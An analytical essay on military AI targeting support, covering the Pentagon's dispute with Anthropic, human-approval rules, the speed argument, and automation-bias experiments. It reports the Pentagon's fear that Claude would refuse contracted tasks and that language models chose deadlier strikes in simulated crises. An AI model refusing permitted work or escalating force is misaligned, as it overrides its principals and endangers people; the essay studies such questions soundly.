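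A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department believed its contract allowed. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the legal test concerned the company's actions, not its motives. They also had "no quarrel" with the California findings, because this power did not require a bad motive (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

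Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports. The majority's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work. The California ruling against the other designation also stands. Anthropic said after the appeal decision that it was considering further review.

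Other companies accepted the Pentagon's standard. xAI reportedly agreed to it for classified work in February. OpenAI announced an agreement soon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and published some of its terms. These allow all lawful purposes but bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends on rules the government can change, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack.

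NSPM-11 strengthened the government's position in June. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their AI. The text is slightly narrower because it refers to a repeated pattern of conduct, but a supplier would have good reason to take the broader reading seriously.

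The dispute had little to do with how carefully anyone reviews a target. Anthropic's restriction concerned weapons that attack without human approval, whereas Claude reportedly helped people in Maven find targets and write summaries. Both Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's would probably have allowed an officer to approve every target within ten seconds.

### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed rules in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The rules would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly with a provision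 to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

Responsibility alone is a weak safeguard, because a commander can be responsible for a mistake they had no means of noticing. The draft's practical requirements are more useful. Operators would need adequate monitoring data and the ability to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

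Records of target selection would help investigators establish what a reviewer saw before a bad strike. Near-miss reports could cover proposals that somebody stopped in time. The Pentagon's testing office would check whether systems work in realistic conditions, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The draft prohibits AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. For conventional attacks, it sets no minimum review time and does not require a second source of information. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

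The draft is not law. A vote to open debate in the Senate failed on 14 July, and on 22 July the House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

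The November elections may help the proposal even if this year's bill fails. Much of the committee's text comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won both chambers, which puts Reed in line to chair the committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Which rules a nominal check would satisfy

No rule here uses the term "substantive check", so the answers in the table are a matter of interpretation.

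| Rule | Does it reach decision support? | Would a nominal check satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in attack | Yes | No, where a better check was feasible |
| Directive 3000.09 | Perhaps, if the software is part of a weapon system | Possibly, if operators are trained and the system allows them to exercise judgment |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Not in spirit, but the declaration is voluntary |
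| "Any lawful use" contracts | Yes | Yes, as far as the contract is concerned |
| Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons | Not while a person approves each attack | Probably |
| Senate committee draft | Probably, as it covers military AI | Less easily, because of the records, but it is not law |
| The instrument under discussion in Geneva | Probably not | Perhaps, since approval may keep a system outside it |

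Only the law of armed conflict both binds the person who approves a target and requires something close to a substantive check. To do "everything feasible" to verify a target, a reviewer has to look beyond the machine's label when other evidence is available. The duty to cancel an attack is of little use unless someone has the authority and the means to stop it. A reviewer also needs time and competence to verify a target or cancel an attack, but the law is less definite about these.

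The duty to do everything feasible is hard to enforce, which is its main weakness. Whether an officer met it depends on what was on the screen, what else was available and how long the officer looked. If anyone recorded this information, the attacking force usually holds it. An approval in the log looks the same whether the officer took ten seconds or an hour.

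## The argument that faster decisions require fewer humans

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to make the checks that are feasible, and fewer are feasible when time is short. How much they must check therefore depends partly on how quickly they need to decide. People who want faster decisions often cite John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Taken to its conclusion, their reasoning implies that a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't.

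### What Boyd argued

Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), published after his death, reproduces slides from his briefings, mostly in a 1987 version. He starts from air combat, where he wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent, so that the pilot could choose when to engage or make an attacker overshoot. He then generalised that a force should operate at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better yet, get inside the opponent's OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop. Events would then confuse the opponent, whose picture of the battle would no longer match what was happening.

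Speed is only one way to bring this about. The slides recommend both compressing one's own time and stretching out the opponent's, which deception can do. For example, a defender might spot a column heading for a northern bridge and send the reserves there within ten minutes. If the column is a feint and the main attack spends two hours crossing in the south, the defender has decided much faster but is in the wrong place. *Speed versus Quickness*, from Slightly East of New, describes the general case, in which the side with inherently faster loops acts in the wrong direction and loses the initiative.

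Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Orientation comes from their culture, their experience and what is happening around them. An analyst who has spent a month hunting launchers may see a launcher where a farmer would see irrigation pipes. With decision-support software, some of the orientation comes from the classifier's training images and the simulator's assumptions. If those are wrong, completing the loop faster won't correct them.

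He was also sceptical of using equipment to gain speed. After several American command failures, including the evacuation of Saigon, he criticised the official remedy of more sensors, more computers and more "fusion centers". He preferred trust and a shared outlook among officers, and warned that rapid action without harmony ends in chaos. One of his examples, taken from the historian Martin van Creveld, is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the 1967 war. Even in that very fast campaign, Gavish made independent checks by listening to his subordinates' radio networks himself and having staff officers follow two divisions and report back. By his own account, he was once able to correct an "entirely false" impression forming at a brigadier's headquarters.

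INFORMS (2010) summarizes the popular version of Boyd's theory as "the shorter OODA loop always wins" and calls this an oversimplification. OODA Loop (2022), a website named after the theory, includes acting fast among its lessons for decision-makers. A paper from the Dutch research institute HCSS (2025) argues that for Boyd the advantage lay in disrupting an opponent's orientation, not in speed alone.

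Boyd is partly responsible for the confusion. His slides quote a German general's principle that "each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage". As late as 1989, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he described the loop as a simple sequence. He settled on a sketch full of feedback arrows only in the 1990s. But he can hardly have believed that the faster side always wins, since his own list of blitzkrieg campaigns includes failures in Russia, North Africa and the Ardennes alongside the victories in Poland and France.

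### The argument for removing approval

The case for taking people out can be set out in four premises:

1. Acting sooner than an opponent gives a military advantage.
2. Once software has accelerated everything else, human approval is the slowest step left.
3. Opponents will remove human approval from their own systems.
4. A force that keeps it will therefore lose.

Different people accept different parts of this argument. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, finds the belief in speed in the Pentagon's plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to connect sensors and forces across all the services. The plan proposes using AI to speed up the American "decision cycle" relative to an adversary's abilities. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* traces the project's architecture to the OODA loop. Admiral Cooper also praises speed,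 but he rejects the conclusion that it requires fewer humans and promises to keep the human decision. Emil Michael came closer to that conclusion when he cited space-based interceptors with 90 seconds to hit a missile as a reason to revise the Pentagon's policy on autonomy.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that either decisions made without a person would be nearly as good, or the time gained would outweigh the extra mistakes.

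### How automation elsewhere makes approval look slow

If human approval takes a fixed amount of time, removing it saves a larger share of the total as the other steps get faster. The American cycle for planned air attacks takes 72 hours. If approval takes one of those hours (an invented figure), removing it saves 1.4 percent of the time. If software cuts the other 71 hours to one, removing the same approval saves half of the two-hour total.

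| Everything else | Approval | Total | Saved by removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 hours | 1 hour | 72 hours | 1.4% |
| 11 hours | 1 hour | 12 hours | 8.3% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 65 minutes | 92% |

The officer takes an hour in every row. It is the automation of the other steps that makes the officer look like the obstacle.

The percentages can mislead, because removing approval saves one hour however long the rest of the cycle takes. The value of that hour depends on what the opponent can do with it. A force that cuts its cycle from 72 hours to two and keeps approval has already saved 70 of the 71 hours it could save. The last hour matters most when two forces keep reacting to each other, because an opponent with a one-hour cycle can act twice in the time a force with a two-hour cycle acts once.

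Approval also adds to the total time only if other work has to wait for it. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach a target and an officer spends 30 of them reviewing the evidence, removing the review saves no time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention that users of decision-support software can redesign a workflow so that several steps run in parallel. That would often save the time without removing the review.

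Sometimes decisions are delayed because targets are queuing for review. According to GZERO Media, Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. At ten minutes each, reviewing 5,000 targets would take 833 hours, which would require about 35 officers on duty at all times. A commander could add reviewers, or send them only the targets for which there are aircraft and missiles. Manson's figures are for what the system can process, so the actual queue is probably much shorter.

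### What opponents might do

The evidence that opponents will remove human approval is suggestive at best. Johnson cites authors in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, who expect AI to automate the OODA loop for autonomous weapons and to replace human observation and judgment more widely. They also stress training and human-machine interfaces. A newspaper article shows what some officers think, but it is poor evidence of what the Chinese military has decided to field.

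Even a well-founded fear of falling behind would not settle whether to remove human approval. If each side does better without approval whatever the other does, both will remove it, even if both would prefer that neither did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But if each side would rather keep approval as long as the other does, say because automated forces might start a war by accident, both can keep it, provided they trust each other. That trust is hard to establish because nobody can tell from a distance whether a battery is in manual or automatic mode. Johnson reports that several scholars expect a self-fulfilling spiral, in which the fear of falling behind drives each side to do what the other feared.

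The side that requires human approval before firing also won't necessarily lose. An opponent that fires without review may waste its missiles on decoys, and a patient force could exploit that.

### How much time there really is

| Case | Time to decide | What a delay costs | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds to minutes | The missile hits | Strong, within limits |
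| Drone with a jammed link | No contact at all | The attack does not happen | Strong for a target already approved, weak for an open search |
| Fleeting target | Minutes | The target leaves | Depends on how many errors the review catches |
| Planned strike | Hours or days | Usually little | Weak |
| Supply planning | Hours or days | Usually nothing | Very weak |

The argument is strongest for missile defence. A missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second reaches a radar 60 seconds after being detected at 90 kilometres. If the interceptor takes 35 seconds to reach it, 25 seconds remain for the decision, and an officer who takes ten seconds per missile can approve interceptions for only two of a salvo of eight. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that Patriot's auto-fire mode and a similar function in Aegis, a naval counterpart, date from the 1980s. An incoming missile has nobody aboard,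 and hesitating to shoot it down may kill the people below. But aircraft use the same airspace, and in 2003 a Patriot system misidentified an American F-18, the operators failed to correct the error, and the pilot died.

A person who cannot reach a jammed drone cannot approve its attacks, however quickly they decide, and Johnson notes that China and Russia are well equipped for jamming. If someone approved an attack on a particular bridge before launch, the drone can fly on and attack it much as a cruise missile would. A jammed drone that is searching farmland for launchers is far more worrying, because the operator was the only check on its classifier. The force can instead program the drone to return home when it loses contact, but it will lose some missions as a result.

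The trade-off between speed and human review is hardest when targets may soon move. In a hypothetical example, a classifier identifies 100 objects as launchers, and 80 of them are real. Human review takes ten minutes, during which 15 percent of the real launchers drive away. The reviewers never reject a real launcher.

| Review | Launchers attacked | Other vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
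| Ten minutes, catching 15 of the 20 errors | 68 | 5 |
| Ten minutes, catching 1 of the 20 errors | 68 | 19 |

The better review lets 12 launchers escape and spares 15 other vehicles, some of them presumably with families inside. Many commanders would accept that, though perhaps not if each launcher could kill hundreds of people that afternoon. The poor review lets the same 12 launchers escape and spares only one vehicle, so the argument from speed is right about nominal checks. That is as much a reason to improve the check as to abolish it. Having a second drone follow each launcher during the review would also reduce the number that escape.

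The argument fails for most planned strikes. A headquarters building will still be there in an hour, and officers can review the target while crews prepare the aircraft. Supply planning is even slower. In the earlier artillery example, lorries delivered shells every evening, so an officer could spend twenty minutes on the order at noon without delaying the delivery, whereas sending the shells to the wrong battery would delay them by a day.

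### Wrong decisions made sooner

If decisions rest on a poor understanding of the situation, a faster process produces bad decisions faster. Software adds to the problem because its errors tend to repeat. If a classifier regularly misidentified one model of lorry as a target, a force without human review could attack dozens of them before anyone assessed the results.

Defenders of speed can reply that a fast force also corrects its mistakes sooner. Boyd's last sketch supports them up to a point, since it labels a decision a hypothesis and an action a test. Faster correction helps when a mistake can be reversed, such as sending a convoy down the wrong road, but it cannot undo a mistaken strike on a farmhouse.

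They can also reply that people make mistakes too. If a machine alone made fewer errors than a machine with a reviewer, the review would do harm, and only experiments can establish when that is so. But comparing the two under pressure can be misleading. Johnson cites research in which people deferred to machines more when they were rushed and stressed. An organisation that hurries its reviewers may therefore make their review less effective, then cite the poor results as a reason to remove it.

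### Escalation between automated forces

Two automated forces could escalate a confrontation before their governments knew about it. For example, when two navies are at close quarters, one navy's drone might malfunction and turn towards the other's ship, which shoots it down. The first navy's software then classifies the shot as the start of an attack and fires at the ship's radar. If every response takes ten seconds, there could be twelve within two minutes. If even one navy requires an officer to approve retaliation, and approval takes ten minutes, the exchange pauses for that long, although that navy may suffer losses while it waits.

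The American political scientist Michael Horowitz examined such dangers in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. His talk on the same subject, introduced in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, considered arms races, unstable crises and escalation during war. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he said that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner, as well as victory. A government that might lose within hours has a stronger motive to strike first. He also thought that leaders who doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack are more likely to automate parts of their nuclear forces.

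Automation could also slow a crisis down. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, warn that machine speed and automation bias could raise the risk of unintended escalation, but they also see uses that would reduce accidents and give leaders more time. If software identifies a missile two minutes earlier, a president has that much longer to decide, as long as nobody cuts the time allowed for deliberation to match.

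Physical limits also prevent a war at sea from accelerating the way stock trading can, because missiles take time to fly and ships run out of them. And people have escalated many wars without software.

There is little evidence on this question. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, observed that it had received comparatively little systematic attention, and turned to the Cold War for lessons. In Drinkall's simulated crises, language models chose deadlier strikes in later turns, which is worrying, but there were no human players for comparison. In the best-known real case, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged an automated warning of incoming missiles to be false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused it. Johnson writes that Petrov overrode a launch directive, but it was a warning, and others would have had to decide on a launch.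 One case cannot show how often an officer in his position would judge correctly, but it does suggest that the minutes available for human judgment were worth having.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) uses economics to argue that machine learning makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. When a good becomes cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, and machine learning lowers the cost of prediction. According to Georgia Tech, the paper divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, where judgment means working out the best way to act, given one's goals and values.

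A classifier's label is a prediction in the sense that it fills in a missing fact. It takes judgment to decide whether an 84 percent chance that an object is a launcher justifies firing on it when it is beside an occupied farmhouse. If a system finds five times as many possible launchers, that decision comes up five times as often.

The best reply is that a commander can exercise judgment in advance. An order could permit attacks only when the classifier's confidence is above 95 percent and there is no house within 300 metres. The machine would then only be applying a human judgment. This seems right for situations that recur, but it fails when something happens that nobody foresaw, such as refugees camping beside a real launcher.

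Fixed rules also make a system easier to manipulate. According to the article's abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), data and judgment become attractive targets for an opponent. An opponent who learned the 95 percent rule could build decoys that score 96 percent. Boyd similarly worried that forces acting in harmony but without variety would become predictable and eventually unable to adapt.

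Goldfarb and Lindsay expected friction and controversy more than rapid robotic wars. The evidence since then is mixed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found in 2026 that the main obstacle to their proposals was access to data, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory would predict. Decision-support software helped the American campaign against Iran move quickly, which fits the theory less well, although Central Command maintains that people made the final decisions.

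Johnson goes further and claims that AI cannot even complement people's understanding of a strategic environment effectively, reliably or safely. In a later commentary, he calls automating the OODA loop "a bad idea". The first claim seems too strong, because software that counts shells or finds an available tanker helps commanders understand their situation. Johnson also accepts that automation is useful where information is good and the judgments are predictable. He is more persuasive when he argues that the line between prediction and judgment will blur, since software that ranks targets also affects what a commander considers.

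### Limits in advance and the power to stop

Before removing people from the decision, a force that finds approval too slow can let a trained officer at the scene decide. This would save time and keep a person in the loop. Johnson worries that generals with live data will instead be tempted to make small decisions themselves, which would add a slow step where none existed.

Where even that is too slow, commanders can set limits beforehand. A useful model is Boyd's account of the German idea of a mission as a contract, in which the superior says what to achieve and the subordinate chooses how. The subordinate may also object that the mission is not feasible. Software can flag an infeasible mission only under conditions that its designers thought to include.

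An air-defence commander might allow automatic fire only at missiles over the sea, for the next two hours, with at most twelve interceptors. The expiry time guards against acting on old information, and the cap stops a runaway series of shots. Requiring approval before any attack on the launch site would allow a pause between defence and retaliation. The commander has time to consider such limits and consult other sources, so reviewing them can be a substantive check on the general rule, although it cannot catch the software mistaking a particular airliner for a missile.

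A human on the loop can intervene only if they are watching. Suppose the first shot comes five seconds after detection and another follows every ten seconds, while the supervisor needs 20 seconds from detection to notice that something is wrong. The system has already fired twice by then, and the supervisor can prevent only the third shot and those after it. This kind of supervision limits repeated errors but does little about a single one. A built-in delay of 30 seconds would protect the first target too, if the defenders could wait that long.

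Approval and supervision also differ in what happens when nobody responds, for example because an officer is distracted or a link is jammed. The attack does not happen if a person must approve it, but it goes ahead if a person can only veto it. A force can choose the default case by case. It could let a system fire on a missile coming in over open sea unless someone objects, but require approval before the system fires on a lorry beside a farmhouse.

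## Experiments on people who check machine advice

Whether an approval is a real check depends on how often the approver notices mistakes. Researchers can measure this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

### Cadets and civilians at the same task

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians did the task in 2022, and the cadets did the same task in May 2025. Like the cadets, the civilians were young and had attended university.

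Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or to an adversary. A guide showed three features to compare: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. Participants first did five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit. They then did ten test rounds, in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The first five test rounds were easier, and a careful person could still work out the answer from what was visible. In the last five, one of the features was completely hidden.

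After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether to attribute the recommendation to a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether to make the advice right or wrong. About half of the recommendations were therefore wrong. In roughly one round in nine, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

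| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds, with right or wrong advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Participant did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, in rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two pairs of rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice was correct in about half of those, so nobody could make this mistake in them. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a statistical model of 870 rounds across both groups in which the advice was wrong. Doubling the first pair gives 7.8 and 18.0 percent, which is close to the second pair.

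The second pair is more useful for judging a human check because it estimates how likely a wrong recommendation is to get past the reviewer. The first pair would fall if the software made fewer mistakes, even if the reviewers were no more careful. The cadets made so few errors that their rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent, compared with 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the civilians.

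Even the second pair leaves out some wrong answers. "Following" advice means switching to it, so a cadet who mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, and then got the same wrong answer from the AI, does not count. The omission could be large, because in the practice rounds cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent, which is close to chance. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets who started out right would have switched to wrong advice about 10 percent of the time, and civilians about 35 percent.

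Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. Such errors can be just as deadly, as when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification of an airliner in 1988. But the 45 percent is a share of all rounds, including those with wrong advice. If half the rounds had correct advice, participants left their answer unchanged after about nine in ten correct recommendations. Many presumably did so because their answer was already right.

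A similar rough correction from the practice scores suggests that cadets rejected about half of the correct recommendations that contradicted their own answers, and civilians about four-fifths. The cadets may therefore have been better at accepting good advice as well as at refusing bad advice, although the published percentages look the same. Only the participants' first answers in the test could settle this.

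### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the result, but say they cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's military (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

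The study's model gives limited support to the idea that AI training explains the difference. After the model accounted for people's group, their background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, and neither did their trust in AI, practice score, age or sex. Cadets were not randomly assigned to training, so the difference could come from anything that sets West Point apart, including how it selects its students.

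One possible explanation is that the cadets tried harder than the civilians. The cadets were taking a course at their own academy and earned a small bonus for completing the survey, while the civilians were answering a general survey. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in other research. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Much of the evidence for the bias came from online workers judging matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work.

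This is encouraging for a trained image analyst looking at launchers. It is less encouraging for an officer approving a target outside their specialty, because two of the studies that found automation bias tested experts on tasks that were not part of their work.

The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was labelled as not extensively tested (4.6 percent), while the civilians switched about equally often in both cases. The paper gives the cadets' overall switching rate as 6.5 percent in one place and 14 percent in another, so the contrast between the two labels is safer to rely on than either rate.

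Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the label did not indicate accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random. The cadets' habit would protect them only if a label such as "tested" reflected how well the system performed in the conditions they faced.

The design probably made automation bias less likely than it would be at work, because participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using Maven sees the image with a yellow box and a label already on it. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the system gave no warning. Participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer, so the study cannot show whether a reviewer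 would notice a launcher that the classifier missed.

The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people started using chatbots in between. The paper argues that the comparison still holds, because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first reason seems right, but people's willingness to take advice from a machine may have changed more than their understanding of AI.

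### The nine-country study

The civilians were a subset of a much larger sample. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of the nine countries, which included China, Russia, the United States and several US allies, to learn how people's familiarity with AI affects their reliance on it.

Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of each person's background in AI. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a modest background, then fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people distrust AI when they know nothing about it and trust it too much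 once they know a little.

The fall at the top of the curve is less certain than the rest because relatively few respondents had the strong background to which the 16 percent applies. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because half of the advice was right and a person who abandons a wrong answer for a right one has used the system well. On average, respondents got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, about what they would get by guessing, and someone who is guessing does no worse by taking the advice. The share of switches that improved the answer is a better measure. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from around 50 percent for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 percent for those with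 the most, so knowing more about AI seems to have helped them judge when to take the advice.

If the curve is right, the Army's eight-hour Maven course could do harm by teaching people who know nothing about classifiers just enough to trust them too much. This is speculation, because the survey compared different people and did not train anyone. The Army could check by testing operators before and after the course.

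Respondents who were less skilled at the task switched more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, while those with a perfect score switched 18 percent of the time. Perfect scorers switched about 20 percent of the time when the algorithm was well tested and 16 percent when it was still in testing. But respondents followed advice from a well-tested human analyst about 24 percent of the time, regardless of their own skill.

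Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the general public partly by saying that nothing suggested military personnel would do this task differently. The West Point result undermines that assumption, at least for cadets.

### Soldiers who preferred human intelligence

The aircraft task involves no casualties and is not much like approving an attack. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to the real decision by building a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

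Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, according to a Carnegie Endowment essay by one of the researchers (Shereshevsky 2026, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

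Shereshevsky fairly argues that legal and ethical writers have repeated the fear of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. The experiment shows that soldiers do not automatically favour a machine over a person, and it had far more military participants than the West Point study. He stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

The comparison can show whether officers favor human advice over software advice, but not how well they catch the software's errors. Officers could approve 80 percent of wrong strike proposals from human analysts and 70 percent of wrong proposals from software. They would show a preference for human advice but still approve most of the software's mistakes. To measure how well officers catch errors, researchers would have to plant errors that participants could detect and count how many they stopped.

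The effect of detailed information is also hard to judge. According to the abstract, explanations lead to "more thoughtful evaluations", and an officer who can see the sources behind a proposal has more to check. But if explanations mainly raise approval, they help only when the proposal is sound and otherwise do harm.

Other soldiers may ignore the machine. In experiments that the Australian Army Research Centre describes, AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to battlefield decisions. Participants seemed confident enough in what they could perceive directly. The centre warns against concluding that such tools would have no effect in real operations, and calls for research into when people give weight to the tools' output. An analyst at a distant headquarters would presumably rely on the software more than a soldier who can see the farmhouse.

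### Time, reliability and the difficulty of checking

Earlier research links time pressure to automation bias, and Horowitz and Kahn treat that link as well established. Their own experiment adds little evidence for it. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid some of the aircraft's features and always came last. Someone who cannot see an aircraft's tail has good reason to ask for help, even with plenty of time.

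The West Point researchers counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see that the advice was wrong, because a person who followed wrong advice in the harder rounds may have had no way of knowing better. Many real reviews are probably like the harder rounds.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong half the time, so participants had many chances to notice errors. A reviewer who has accepted 200 correct detections in a row has much less reason to check the next one closely.

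Better software can therefore weaken the human check and still reduce the total number of mistakes. Suppose a poor program is wrong in 500 of 1,000 cases, and alert reviewers miss 8 percent of its errors, so 40 get through. A good program is wrong in only 10 cases, but its reviewers have stopped looking closely and miss 60 percent of the errors, so six get through. A commander should prefer the good program. But its reviewers catch only four errors in every 1,000 cases, and they may fail just when they are needed. If snow or new decoys raise the program's errors from 10 to 200 and the reviewers still miss 60 percent, 120 will get through.

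*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgments using the output of an AI they know is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and concludes that giving them meaningful assistance is not straightforward.

Evidence from outside the military covers both kinds of error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users in aviation and monitoring tasks acted on an automated system's wrong advice and overlooked problems it failed to flag. Those systems did not use AI, but the report also finds evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. The size of the effect appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so no single laboratory percentage can be applied to every headquarters.

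### Advice written by language models

The aircraft experiments used one-line recommendations. A language model can give a page of reasons for its recommendation, so the reviewer is judging those reasons as well.

According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible. It cites a review of about 60 studies, which describes how users tend to adopt AI advice without checking it adequately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also warns that fluent and possibly persuasive language may worsen over-reliance.

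Fluency may also affect how well readers think they understand a subject. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports research on office work with language models in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. The same could happen to an officer who reads a clear one-page summary of thousands of detections.

Military staffs may still resist such advice, as the Israeli participants did, but those participants lost their reluctance when they received more detail. Language models are good at producing detail, so a model that wrote a long, plausible rationale for every proposed target might remove the reluctance without making the proposals more accurate. An experiment could test this by attaching equally fluent reasons to right and wrong proposals and comparing how often officers approve each.

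Over-reliance on a summary is harder to measure than over-reliance on a label that is either right or wrong, such as "friendly aircraft", because a summary can omit a crucial fact even when every sentence is accurate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* finds gaps in the existing methods, partly because language models do so many different things. For military use, researchers could summarize reports of "possible launchers", remove the word "possible" from half of the summaries, and see which officers ask for the original reports.

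### Remedies

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This makes sense because someone who has already judged an object to be a farm lorry has to explain the disagreement when the software labels it a launcher, while someone who sees the label first may only look for features that fit it.

Everyone in the West Point study answered before seeing the machine's advice, and some still followed the advice when it was wrong. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how many errors answering first prevented. Answering first might also make people stick to a wrong answer, which would partly explain why so many ignored correct advice.

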